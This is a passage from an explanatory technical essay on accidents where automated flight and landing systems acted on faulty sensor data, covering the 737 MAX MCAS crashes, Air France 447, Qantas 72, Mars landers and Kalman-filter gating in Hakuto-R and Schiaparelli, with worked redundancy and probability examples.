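After the second flap retraction, the data recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 ft per minute. The recorder stopped eight seconds later, as MCAS activated again, and all 189 people on board died.

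According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019), the Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, regulatory lapses and false assumptions about how pilots would respond. They also found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS. The crew had difficulties of their own. The captain had told his colleague that he had flu, and in 2016 an examiner had noted that the first officer had trouble controlling the aircraft by hand.

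Simulator sessions helped separate these causes. Crews who left the flaps out after take-off had no significant trouble with the same false reading, because MCAS never activated. With the flaps up, the aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilots used enough electric trim to counter each MCAS command. When they trimmed too little, as on the accident flight, they could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column.

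### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the take-off time as 05:38 UTC and the crash as 05:44. Shortly after take-off the left angle-of-attack vane began giving erroneous readings and the left stick shaker started. All 157 people on board died in the crash.

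In the Ethiopian crash, the sensor failed for a different reason. In *NTSB Publishes Additional Comments on Ethiopia's Final Report on 737 MAX 8 Accident*, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concludes that the vane broke off when it hit an object, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's final report left out the evidence for this. Better calibration might have saved the Lion Air aircraft but would not have protected this one. The impact and the earlier repair error had the same effect because both made the sensor send MCAS a falsely high angle, which MCAS did not check.

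The investigators disagreed about the crew's role. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* records that the final report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by the false angle. The French agency BEA (2023) accepted this analysis of MCAS but wanted the report to say more about the crew's performance between the loss of the vane and the first activation. The NTSB also objected to a finding about missing documentation, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played an even greater role.

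These criticisms do not justify the original design. Even if the crew made serious mistakes, one broken vane had given them a false stall warning and unreliable displays just after take-off. The procedure was not easy to carry out either. The Flight Safety Foundation, citing the preliminary report, notes that the crew tried to trim by hand and found that it was not working. Knowing about MCAS was therefore not enough to make the aircraft safe.

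### How the design passed review

Before certification, a manufacturer must consider what would happen if each function stopped working or acted when it shouldn't. Engineers then assign each failure to a class based on its severity. A "catastrophic" failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and its probability must be at most one in a billion. A "hazardous" failure can burden the pilots so heavily that they may not perform their tasks accurately. A "major" failure reduces safety margins and significantly increases the pilots' workload. Designs need less protection against failures in the less severe classes.

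Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts faulty assumptions about response times among the main failures of the programme. It also describes a test by a Boeing pilot in which a ten-second response proved "catastrophic".

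The Lion Air data suggest another problem with the assumption, because a pilot who can react quickly to one event may not be able to keep doing so. The captain interrupted most of the MCAS commands within three to seven seconds, so his individual reactions were close to what Boeing expected. But he had to react more than 20 times while also dealing with the stick shaker, conflicting displays and instructions from controllers.

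Boeing also increased the function's authority during development. An early version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6° per activation. To make MCAS work at lower speeds, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5°. Even the higher figure understates what MCAS could do, since it limits one activation and not the total. The total movement is roughly:

movement = rate × duration × number of activations

The first activation on the Lion Air aircraft moved the stabiliser 2.3 units in ten seconds. Starting from 6.1 units, one such command leaves the stabiliser at 3.8, and a second leaves it at 1.5 if the pilots do not correct the first. The accident flight's rapid descent began at about 1.5 units, so two full activations were enough to reach that point, and nothing in the software prevented a third. A reviewer who looked only at the size of a single command would have missed this cumulative effect.

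The second vane could have prevented both accidents. It was already on the aircraft and sent its reading to the other flight control computer, but MCAS did not compare the two readings. In one simulator session, the investigators applied the bias to the right-hand vane while the left-hand computer was in charge, and MCAS did not activate falsely. The left-hand computer takes charge when the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. A faulty vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not the next.

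The House committee's Democratic majority staff also blamed production pressure at Boeing and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Their report includes sections on fragmented oversight of MCAS and on a chief project engineer who approved the system without fully understanding it. The inquiry was political, but it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and its account of pilot response agrees with the Indonesian findings.

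### What the redesign removed

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX after the second crash. For its return, the FAA set a stricter requirement that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. Boeing then changed MCAS and the systems around it.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS uses both vanes | One false reading can no longer activate it |
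| One activation for each high-angle event, with no reset until the angle has become low again | Repeated commands after the pilot trims |
| A limit that leaves the elevators enough movement to control the nose | A stabiliser position that the pilots cannot overcome by pulling |
| A monitor that compares the stabiliser commands of the two flight control computers | A runaway caused by a computer fault instead of a vane |
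| AOA DISAGREE works on every aircraft | A disagreement between vanes that the crew cannot see |
| An independent final check after sensor repairs | A calibration error that the repair shop's own instrument hides |

Of the first three changes, comparing the two vanes makes one cause of false activation less likely, while the limits on repetition and stabiliser movement reduce the harm from any false activation. The comparison can't determine which vane is right, so MCAS has to stay off when they disagree. This is acceptable because the aircraft doesn't need MCAS in ordinary flight. If both vanes gave the same false high reading, the comparison would not detect the error, but the limits would still leave the pilots in control.

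Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and proposed extra pilot training. The procedures and training still matter because the redesign does not make the vanes reliable. A false reading can still set off the stick shaker and distort one pilot's speed and altitude readings. This concerned the European Union's aviation regulator, which cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021 but obtained Boeing's agreement to make the aircraft more resistant to vane failures.

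The House committee's main remaining criticism was about certification. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the original aircraft had complied with the rules. If so, the committee argued, the rules had allowed into service an aircraft that crashed twice in five months, and the regulatory system needed repair. Correcting MCAS does not address this criticism, because another function with too much authority could be certified through the same process.

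### The same defect in an autothrottle and a Mars lander

In two losses before the MAX accidents, a system with large authority also acted on a single unchecked reading, very probably in one case and certainly in the other.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot on and its autothrottle setting engine power automatically. According to an early statement by the Dutch Safety Board, the left radio altimeter's reading suddenly dropped from 1,950 ft to −8 ft. The autothrottle switched to a mode that closes the throttles just before touchdown. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives explains that this mode normally starts only below 27 ft, but that the false reading met that condition and the flaps were already in a landing position.

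The engines went to idle while the autopilot continued to follow the descent path to the runway. With too little power, the autopilot could stay on the path only by raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft towards a stall. Four crew members and five passengers died, and 120 people were injured (Dutch Safety Board, 2010).

The right radio altimeter and the pressure altimeter were correct. An aircraft also cannot descend 1,958 ft instantly, so comparing the reading with the previous one would have shown that something was wrong. The crew had noticed trouble with the left radio altimeter earlier in the descent, but Dekker (2023), in a human-factors report on the accident, notes that the cockpit had no failure flag or warning light for it. The manuals had no procedure for radio altimeter errors and no explanation that the autothrottle relied on the left one.

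Here too, the pilots were supposed to be the safeguard. Albright, a pilot who wrote a case study of the crash, says Boeing knew that a faulty altimeter could close the throttles in flight, but reasoned that other cockpit warnings would alert the crew. This is one pilot's account, though it resembles the reasoning behind MCAS. The final report also assigned the crew some of the responsibility. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the pilots neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the approach. The high approach made the fault harder to notice because an aircraft losing height quickly needs little power anyway.

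NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in December 1999, had no pilot as a safeguard. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and a signal from one leg was enough to shut down the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they could produce a brief false signal. The software could store this signal and treat it as a landing when it began to check for one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the engines probably stopped about 130 ft above the surface, and the lander probably hit the ground at about 50 mph.

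This is only the probable cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the review board found compelling evidence of an early shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it, and could not rule out other failures such as an unsuitable landing site. Young was more confident in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, where he considered an early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached that stage of the descent.

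The lander's software had more authority than MCAS. It could switch off the engines with one command, and controllers on Earth could not have intervened, because the fall would have lasted only a few seconds and a radio signal from Mars takes minutes to arrive. Limiting the command's size would have made no sense, because an engine that keeps running after touchdown is also dangerous. The engineers needed a better condition for shutdown. Young notes that false signals are common in sensors attached to moving parts, yet nobody had required the software to clear them before using the sensors to detect a landing. A ground test of the whole lander could have revealed the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly because of a design error, and the engineers did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

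## Several sensors that fail together

The Mars lander had three touchdown sensors, but its software let any one of them stop the engines. Requiring two to agree would have been safer, though it might not have saved the lander. All three legs had to unfold, so the same movement could have produced a false signal in more than one sensor. Extra sensors give much less protection when one event can affect several of them.

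### Comparing two sensors and voting among three

A computer with two sensors can compare their readings and raise an alarm if they differ. It needs a threshold, because even healthy sensors never agree exactly, and usually a delay, to ignore brief differences. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* quotes the BEA on that aircraft's settings. The two airspeeds must differ by more than 5 knots (kt) for five seconds. The angle-of-attack threshold is 10°, as on the MAX, so vanes 8° apart raise no alarm.

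A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, so the system has to stop using both, as the redesigned MCAS does. Suppose each sensor has a probability p = 0.001 of being faulty on a given flight, and that the faults are independent. Both are faulty with probability p², or one in a million, while exactly one is faulty with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 2 in 1,000. Compared with a single sensor, a pair makes an undetected error much rarer but interrupts the function about twice as often, which is tolerable for MCAS but not for airspeed.

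With three sensors, a system can continue after one fault by two-out-of-three voting, which means using a value that at least two sensors support. The BEA's report on the loss of Air France flight 447 explains how the flight control computers of the Airbus A330 do this for airspeed:

1. Normally the computers use the median, the middle one of the three values.
2. If one value differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining pair.
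3. If the remaining pair then differ too much, the computers reject both and change from "normal law" to "alternate law".

A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law prevents the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, while alternate law only gives a stall warning.

The median limits the damage from one bad reading better than an average does. For example, if the three speeds are 272, 270 and 97 kt, the average is 213 kt but the median is 270 kt. A single faulty sensor cannot move the median outside the range of the other two, however large its error.

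### Why adding identical sensors stops helping

A two-out-of-three vote fails if at least two sensors are faulty. Three different pairs can fail while the remaining sensor works, which gives a probability of 3p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The total is:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.001 this is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

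Multiplying the probabilities in this way is valid only if the faults are independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several redundant parts at once. The cause might be ice, a maintenance mistake repeated on every sensor, or an attacker who falsifies several signals together. Suppose 5% of the faults in the example come from a cause that affects all three sensors. All three then fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The other 95% of faults remain independent and add 3 × 0.00095², or about 2.7 in a million. The vote now fails about 53 times in a million, roughly 18 times as often as before.

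The same calculation shows that larger groups of sensors add little. The numbers are illustrative, and the vote fails when a majority of the sensors are faulty.

| Identical sensors | Failures per million flights, all faults independent | Failures per million flights, 5% of faults common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 52.7 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50.0 |
| 7 | less than 0.0001 | 50.0 |

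Going from three sensors to five cuts independent failures by a factor of 300 but reduces the total in the last column by only 5%. Adding more identical sensors cannot bring the total below 50. With three sensors, reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 2.5% brings the total to about 28.

The formula counts every double fault as a failure of the vote, but the consequences depend on whether the faulty sensors agree. If they disagree with each other, the computers can detect the problem and stop using them. If they agree on a wrong value, they outvote the correct sensor. A common cause can easily make sensors produce the same wrong value, but independent faults seldom do.

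### Two frozen vanes that agreed

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in southern France as flight 888T. The crew were to check the aircraft's systems before it went back to its owner, Air New Zealand. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water had entered at least two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze shortly after the aircraft reached about 32,000 ft and held two of the sensors' vanes at roughly 4°, a normal angle for cruising flight.

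Albright (2016) reproduces the BEA's finding that the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning because the vanes stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle. The investigation also tested how the water could have got in. BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) report in *Hands across the sea* that a high-pressure jet could push a small amount of water into a sensor, enough to block it after freezing. They also found that when manufacturers qualify a sensor, the waterproofing test need not reproduce how it sits on the aircraft, but they did not consider this gap a cause of the accident.

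The crew's list included slowing down until the stall protection took over. Airbus's manual specifies about 14,000 ft for this check, but the crew tried it at about 3,000 ft on the approach to Perpignan. They had been improvising since a controller refused some of their manoeuvres. The captain closed the throttles, pulled the stick back and waited. The frozen vanes still showed a cruising angle of attack, so the protection never activated.

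At 99 kt the third vane, which was working, set off the stall warning. The captain responded correctly by applying full power and pushing the nose down. But the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed. Violent rolling then made the measured airspeeds diverge. The computers treated this as a failure of all three air data computers and changed to direct law, which has no automatic trim, and nobody trimmed by hand. The engines and the stabiliser together pushed the nose up more than 50°, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

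A majority vote could not have helped, because the median of two readings near 4° and one much larger value is still near 4°. The stall warning responded to the working vane, possibly because it used the highest valid angle instead of a vote, as the BEA describes for the A330. This rule produces more false warnings, but a warning cannot move a control.

In 2014, near Pamplona, Spain, the flight computer on an Airbus A321 rejected a correct sensor. Two of the aircraft's three vanes froze during the climb, and both reported 4.5°. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, the angle at which the stall protection takes over depends on speed and had fallen to 4.2°. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose. The working vane now gave a different value from the other two, and the computer discarded it because its program treated two similar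 values as correct.

The pilots could hold the aircraft level only by keeping the stick about two-thirds of the way back. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that switching off one of the two air data units that had frozen vanes put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection. Near Pamplona, the frozen angle was high enough to start an unnecessary protection, whereas at Perpignan the same type of fault kept a necessary protection from starting because the frozen angle was too low.

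After Perpignan, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published safety information on check flights. It responded to the Pamplona incident with an emergency procedure for crews, and later ordered the replacement of angle-of-attack sensors on the A320 family. The new sensors address the cause of the freezing and the crew procedure deals with its effects, but neither changes the rule that two matching values outvote a third.

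### Air France 447 and the handover to the crew

An aircraft measures airspeed with forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. They record total pressure, which is the pressure of air that comes to rest inside them. The air data computer calculates speed from the difference between total and static pressure. The BEA explains that ice crystals at high altitude bounce off the outside of a probe but can enter its opening. They build up inside if they arrive faster than the heater and drain holes can remove them. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, as if the aircraft had slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

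A false speed reading also distorts the altitude and temperature readings, because the computer uses speed to correct them. The BEA calculated this effect for an A330-200 when icing reduces its measured Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Quantity | True value | Value shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude (ft) | 35,000 | about 34,700 |
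| Calibrated airspeed, the speed pilots fly by (kt) | 272 | 97 |
| Outside temperature (°C) | −54 | −31 |
| True airspeed, the speed through the air (kt) | 461 | 182 |
| Wind (kt) | 30 headwind | 249 tailwind |

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330-200, was cruising at 35,000 ft from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left the cockpit, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals obstructed the pitot probes, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The computers rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and changed to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation says the system reacted as designed.

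The co-pilot who was flying raised the nose. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 ft per minute, lost speed and stalled. Within about four and a half minutes it had fallen from cruising flight into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

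The vote kept the autopilot from acting on a false speed, but the computers had no other speed to use, so they handed the flying to the pilots. At the same moment, they removed the protection that would have kept the pilots from stalling. According to the BEA, the normal angle of attack in cruise at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the stall warning, and the pilots had no display of their angle of attack.

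The speed on the left display was invalid for only 29 seconds, and keeping the pitch and engine power roughly unchanged would probably have been enough until it recovered. A procedure for unreliable airspeed existed, but AVweb reports that neither co-pilot called for it or had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. In *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the BEA also lists the crew's failure to connect the missing speeds with this procedure in the sequence of events, and therefore attributes the accident to the handling as well as the ice. Handing control to people is a reliable fallback only if they know what has failed and have practised the response.

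Two other design rules could make such a situation more confusing. The flight director's crossbars, which guide the pilot's stick movements, disappear when at least two of the three air data sources are invalid. Unless the crew have switched the flight director off, the crossbars return automatically once two sources agree again for about a second, even if they agree only because their probes have the same error.

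Under the other rule, if all three measured speeds fall below 60 kt, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops. This prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow to align the vanes. But in a deep stall, it can silence a true warning. If the pilot then correctly lowers the nose and the speed rises, the warning can start again, which makes the right action seem wrong.

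### Dissimilar sensors and calculated airspeed

Dissimilar sensors measure the same thing by different physical principles, so one cause is less likely to make them all fail. Ice can block every pitot probe, but it does not affect the accelerometers and gyroscopes inside the aircraft. Those instruments do not measure airspeed, so estimating it from their readings requires a model.

One method uses the wind. For a wind along the flight path, true airspeed is the ground speed plus the headwind. In the BEA's example, a true airspeed of 461 kt and a 30 kt headwind give a ground speed of 431 kt, which icing does not change. When the measured airspeed drops to 182 kt, the computed wind becomes a tailwind of 431 − 182 = 249 kt. A 30 kt headwind cannot turn into a 249 kt tailwind within seconds, so the measured airspeed is almost certainly wrong. Adding the last reliable headwind to the ground speed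 gives the correct value, 431 + 30 = 461 kt. This estimate gets worse as the real wind changes, but it is only needed for the minute or two that icing usually takes to clear.

Another method uses lift. For a given flap setting, and ignoring the effects of Mach number, lift follows approximately:

n × W = k × V² × (α − α₀)

W is the aircraft's weight, n is the load factor (lift divided by weight, which is 1 in level flight), V is the calibrated airspeed, α is the angle of attack, α₀ is the angle at which the wing produces no lift, and k is a constant. Suppose that α − α₀ is 5° in level flight at 272 kt. Level flight at 97 kt would need α − α₀ to be 5° × (272/97)², or about 39°, which is far beyond the stall. If the aircraft is still flying level, the reading of 97 kt must be false. Solving the equation for V estimates the speed without a pitot probe.

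The equation can also reveal a frozen vane. During the check near Perpignan, the A320 slowed from 136 to 99 kt in nearly level flight with its flaps in the landing position. Its angle of attack, measured from α₀, must have risen by a factor of about (136/99)², or 1.9, but two vanes had not moved. Comparing each vane with the equation would have given the same result whether or not the two vanes agreed with each other.

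The aircraft did carry out a related check. One computer estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen vanes made the two estimates differ, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight. The crew did not notice the message, which did not mention the vanes. Albright's extracts from the BEA report record this as a missed message, but a clearer one would have given the crew a better chance of understanding the problem.

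Airbus may have since added a direct check. Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023), posting anonymously on a pilots' forum, discuss A320 software that compares each vane's reading with the load factor. The software reportedly rejects implausible values even when two vanes agree, and switches to alternate law if it rejects two. The forum exchange is weak evidence, but the method follows from the equation above.

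Calculated values can also share a cause of failure. An airspeed calculated from the angle of attack is useless if the vanes that measure the angle freeze along with the probes, and every lift calculation is wrong if somebody has entered the wrong weight. Pilots can also get an approximate speed from known combinations of pitch and engine power, which don't depend on the vanes or the probes. Designers therefore gain most from combining methods with different weaknesses.

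### Qantas 72 and the limits of a filter

A redundant system can also fail when only one source is faulty, if the software that compares the sources has a flaw. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 ft. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units began to send brief false values, or spikes. These units process readings from the vanes, pressure probes and motion sensors. The fault was probably in the unit's processor rather than in a vane, with the processor attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another.

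The flight control computers had a filter for such spikes. When the three angle-of-attack values agreed, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, so an isolated spike had no effect. But if another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, as the storage period ended, the computers could accept it.

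The flight data recorder stored a value of 50.625° immediately before the aircraft pitched down. Averaging that with a normal angle of about 2° gives roughly 26°, which would mean a severe stall. The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The aircraft reached 8.4° nose-down and lost 650 ft, and almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. A smaller pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

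The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the elevators took one to two seconds to respond. The ATSB's data show that the faulty unit had marked its spikes as valid, while unit 2 showed no errors at any time. The median of 50.6°, 2° and 2° is 2°, so using a median would have excluded the spikes. The formula for two-out-of-three voting does not account for this failure because it assumes that the voter always works.

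The flaw was extremely hard to find through flight experience. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 also failed to reveal it, because they did not fully cover frequent spikes from one unit.

Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that showed this type of fault, and EASA made the procedure mandatory. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the permanent repair. The new software still averages units 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second storage period. It also monitors each angle for oscillation and, if it finds a problem, rejects the associated air data source for the rest of the flight. Rejecting the source for that long matters because a unit with an intermittent fault can appear healthy between spikes, and the old filter went back to using its data after each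 one.

### The A320 action of 2025

On 30 October 2025 an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 briefly pitched down without a command. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* quotes EASA's statement that the autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost little altitude. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer, one of the computers that move the control surfaces, as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

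EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring operators to install a computer without the problem before further flights. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) puts the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000. The directive warned that in the worst case an elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, according to a forum post that reproduces part of it (Homo Aeroportus, *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320*, 2025).

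EASA (2026) traces the weakness to a software update. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, but it is less clear how new software could make this more dangerous. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, speculates that a condition in the new code could be more vulnerable to a flipped bit.

More vanes or probes would not help with this problem, because a flight control computer can corrupt its data after all the sensors have reported correctly. On Qantas 72, the faulty processor was in a unit that supplied readings, so the flight control computers could compare its output with that of two healthy units. Detecting corruption inside a flight control computer requires an internal check or a comparison with another computer's commands, as on the redesigned 737 MAX. Computers that run the same software still share its design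 errors. A single radiation strike may affect only one of them, but the update had introduced the same weakness in thousands of aircraft.

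## Checking readings against a model

An aircraft's computer can detect blocked pitot probes without a second set of probes by comparing their readings with an airspeed calculated from the aircraft's motion. Many autonomous systems check every sensor reading in a similar way, usually with a Kalman filter, which predicts the reading, and a gate, which discards readings too far from the prediction. The gate protects the system from a broken sensor, but when the prediction is wrong, it can also discard the correct readings needed to fix it.

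### The filter's cycle

Navigation systems typically contain a Kalman filter (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019, *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, US Navy report). The filter repeats four steps, often many times a second.

1. Predict. The system model carries the old estimate forward. A lander that was at 2,100 m and descending at 100 m/s should be at 2,000 m one second later. The variance of the estimate, P, rises by an amount Q to cover whatever the model leaves out.
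2. Compare. The filter works out what the sensor should read and subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual.
3. Gate. If the residual is too large, the filter skips the next step and keeps the prediction.
4. Update. Otherwise it moves the estimate towards the reading by the gain K, and P shrinks to (1 − K)P.

Most filters estimate several quantities together. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a guide to open-source autopilot software for drones, explains that a satellite position reading can also correct the estimated velocity, angles and gyroscope bias, because the filter tracks how the errors in its estimates are correlated. For example, if a drone is repeatedly further north than predicted, its estimated northward speed is probably too low.

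The gate needs a measure of how surprising a residual is. A residual contains the error of the prediction and the error of the sensor. If the two are independent, their variances add up, so the expected variance of the residual is S = P + R. The score is:

score = residual² / S

The gate squares the number of standard deviations between the reading and the prediction, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds a limit, commonly 9 (three standard deviations). If the errors are normally distributed and the values of P and R are correct, this limit rejects about one good reading in 370.

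### A lander over uneven ground

Suppose a lander's predicted height is 2,000 m, with a typical error of 100 m. Its rangefinder, which has a typical error of 20 m, reads 5,000 m.

- S = 100² + 20² = 10,400
- residual = 5,000 − 2,000 = 3,000 m
- score = 3,000² / 10,400 ≈ 865

The score is far above 9, so the filter rejects the reading. This is the right decision if the rangefinder has failed. But the lander may have just crossed the edge of a deep crater, in which case the reading is true.

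Now suppose the designers add an uncertainty of 1,500 m for the height of the terrain. S becomes 10,400 + 1,500² = 2,260,400, the score falls to about 4, and the filter accepts the same reading.

A filter that accepts the reading can still produce a bad estimate, depending on which variance includes the terrain. If the filter estimates height above the ground directly below, terrain uncertainty belongs in P, so the gain is almost 1 and the new estimate is about 5,000 m. If it estimates altitude above a fixed reference level, unknown terrain is an error in the measurement and belongs in R, so the gain is 0.004 and the new estimate is only 2,013 m. That may be a good altitude estimate, but an engine controller that used it as height above the ground would be wrong by almost 3 km.

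The wider gate also catches fewer faults. With the original S, the filter rejects any reading more than about 306 m from the prediction. With the terrain term, a rangefinder could be wrong by 4,500 m and still pass. A terrain map is a better solution because it changes the prediction. If the map shows a 3,000 m drop and has a typical error of 50 m, the predicted reading is 5,000 m and the filter accepts readings within about 341 m of that.

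### Testing the stated uncertainty

If P and R are realistic, the score should average about 1. An average of 4 would mean that the residuals are typically twice as large as the filter's variances imply. *Filter Tuning Using the Chi-Squared Statistic* describes a related test for the filter that supports NASA's Aqua and Aura satellites. The test compares the filter's prediction errors with its estimated uncertainty. Operators can also monitor how close readings come to the gate's limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, the drone software logs a ratio for each sensor and rejects readings when the ratio exceeds 1. Values below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors, so a ratio that keeps rising gives some warning.

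The computed uncertainty P can be too small even if the designers described every sensor correctly. Some readings, such as a robot's distance to a landmark, are nonlinear functions of the state. Engineers often handle these with an extended Kalman filter, which treats the function as a straight line near the current estimate. This approximation can make P shrink faster than the real error. The gate then narrows around a wrong prediction and starts to exclude correct readings.

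*Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a delay can also cause a filter to reject an accurate measurement, especially from a camera, because image processing takes time. Suppose S is 500 and a lander is descending at 100 m/s. A perfect height measurement that arrives 0.7 seconds late is 70 m too high by the time the filter uses it. Its score is 70² / 500, or 9.8, so the gate rejects it.

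### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, because the lander's software rejected a correct altitude reading. The lander began its descent from about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japan time. It had a laser rangefinder and an inertial measurement unit, which senses the craft's acceleration and rotation. The altitudes from the two instruments agreed at first, according to a company briefing that SpaceNews reported.

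The lander then passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, and the rangefinder's altitude reading rose by about 3 km. ispace (2023) found that the measured altitude then differed from the estimated altitude by more than expected. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder.

The rest of the descent went almost exactly to plan, but about 5 km too high. The lander was upright and had slowed to less than 1 m/s when its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept descending slowly under power, but at 1 m/s it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground, and its fuel ran out first. It then fell and hit the surface at over 100 m/s. The rim accounts for about 3 km of the error, and ispace did not break down the rest in its announcement.

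Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rejection rule was meant to make the control system more robust to sensor failure. The rule also suited the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump in a reading would almost certainly have been a fault. ispace switched to Atlas Crater after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The American firm Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

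### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency sent to Mars in 2016. Its software detected a conflict between two sources of data but treated the wrong one as faulty. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry report, traces the lander's crash to the opening of the parachute on 19 October.

The lander swung about 2.5 times a second under the opening parachute, rotating faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit set a saturation flag, and while the flag remained set, the software treated the lander as rotating at the sensor's maximum rate. The lander's actual back-and-forth rotations largely cancelled out, but the software kept adding rotation in one direction.

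Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At an illustrative rate of 150° per second, a flag of that length adds only about 2° of error, whereas one lasting 1.1 seconds adds 165°. The actual error was about 165°, so the software estimated that the lander was almost upside down. Nobody had recorded the flag's duration when accepting the unit, or tested the unit's saturation behaviour after delivery.

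The wrong angle led to the crash in four steps.

1. The radar altimeter switched on and measured the distance to the ground along its beam. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get altitude. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so an illustrative distance of 4,000 m gives an altitude of about −3,860 m.
2. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial data failed for more than five seconds. The software used the radar anyway, since landing was impossible without it, but kept the wrong tilt.
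3. The negative altitude was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the lander released it.
4. The thrusters started, but the software was to switch them off when the lander's energy fell below a threshold. For each kilogram, energy is gravity times altitude plus half the speed squared. With Martian gravity of 3.7 m/s² and an illustrative speed of 80 m/s, this gives 3.7 × (−3,860) + 80²/2, or about −11,100 joules, so the condition was met immediately.

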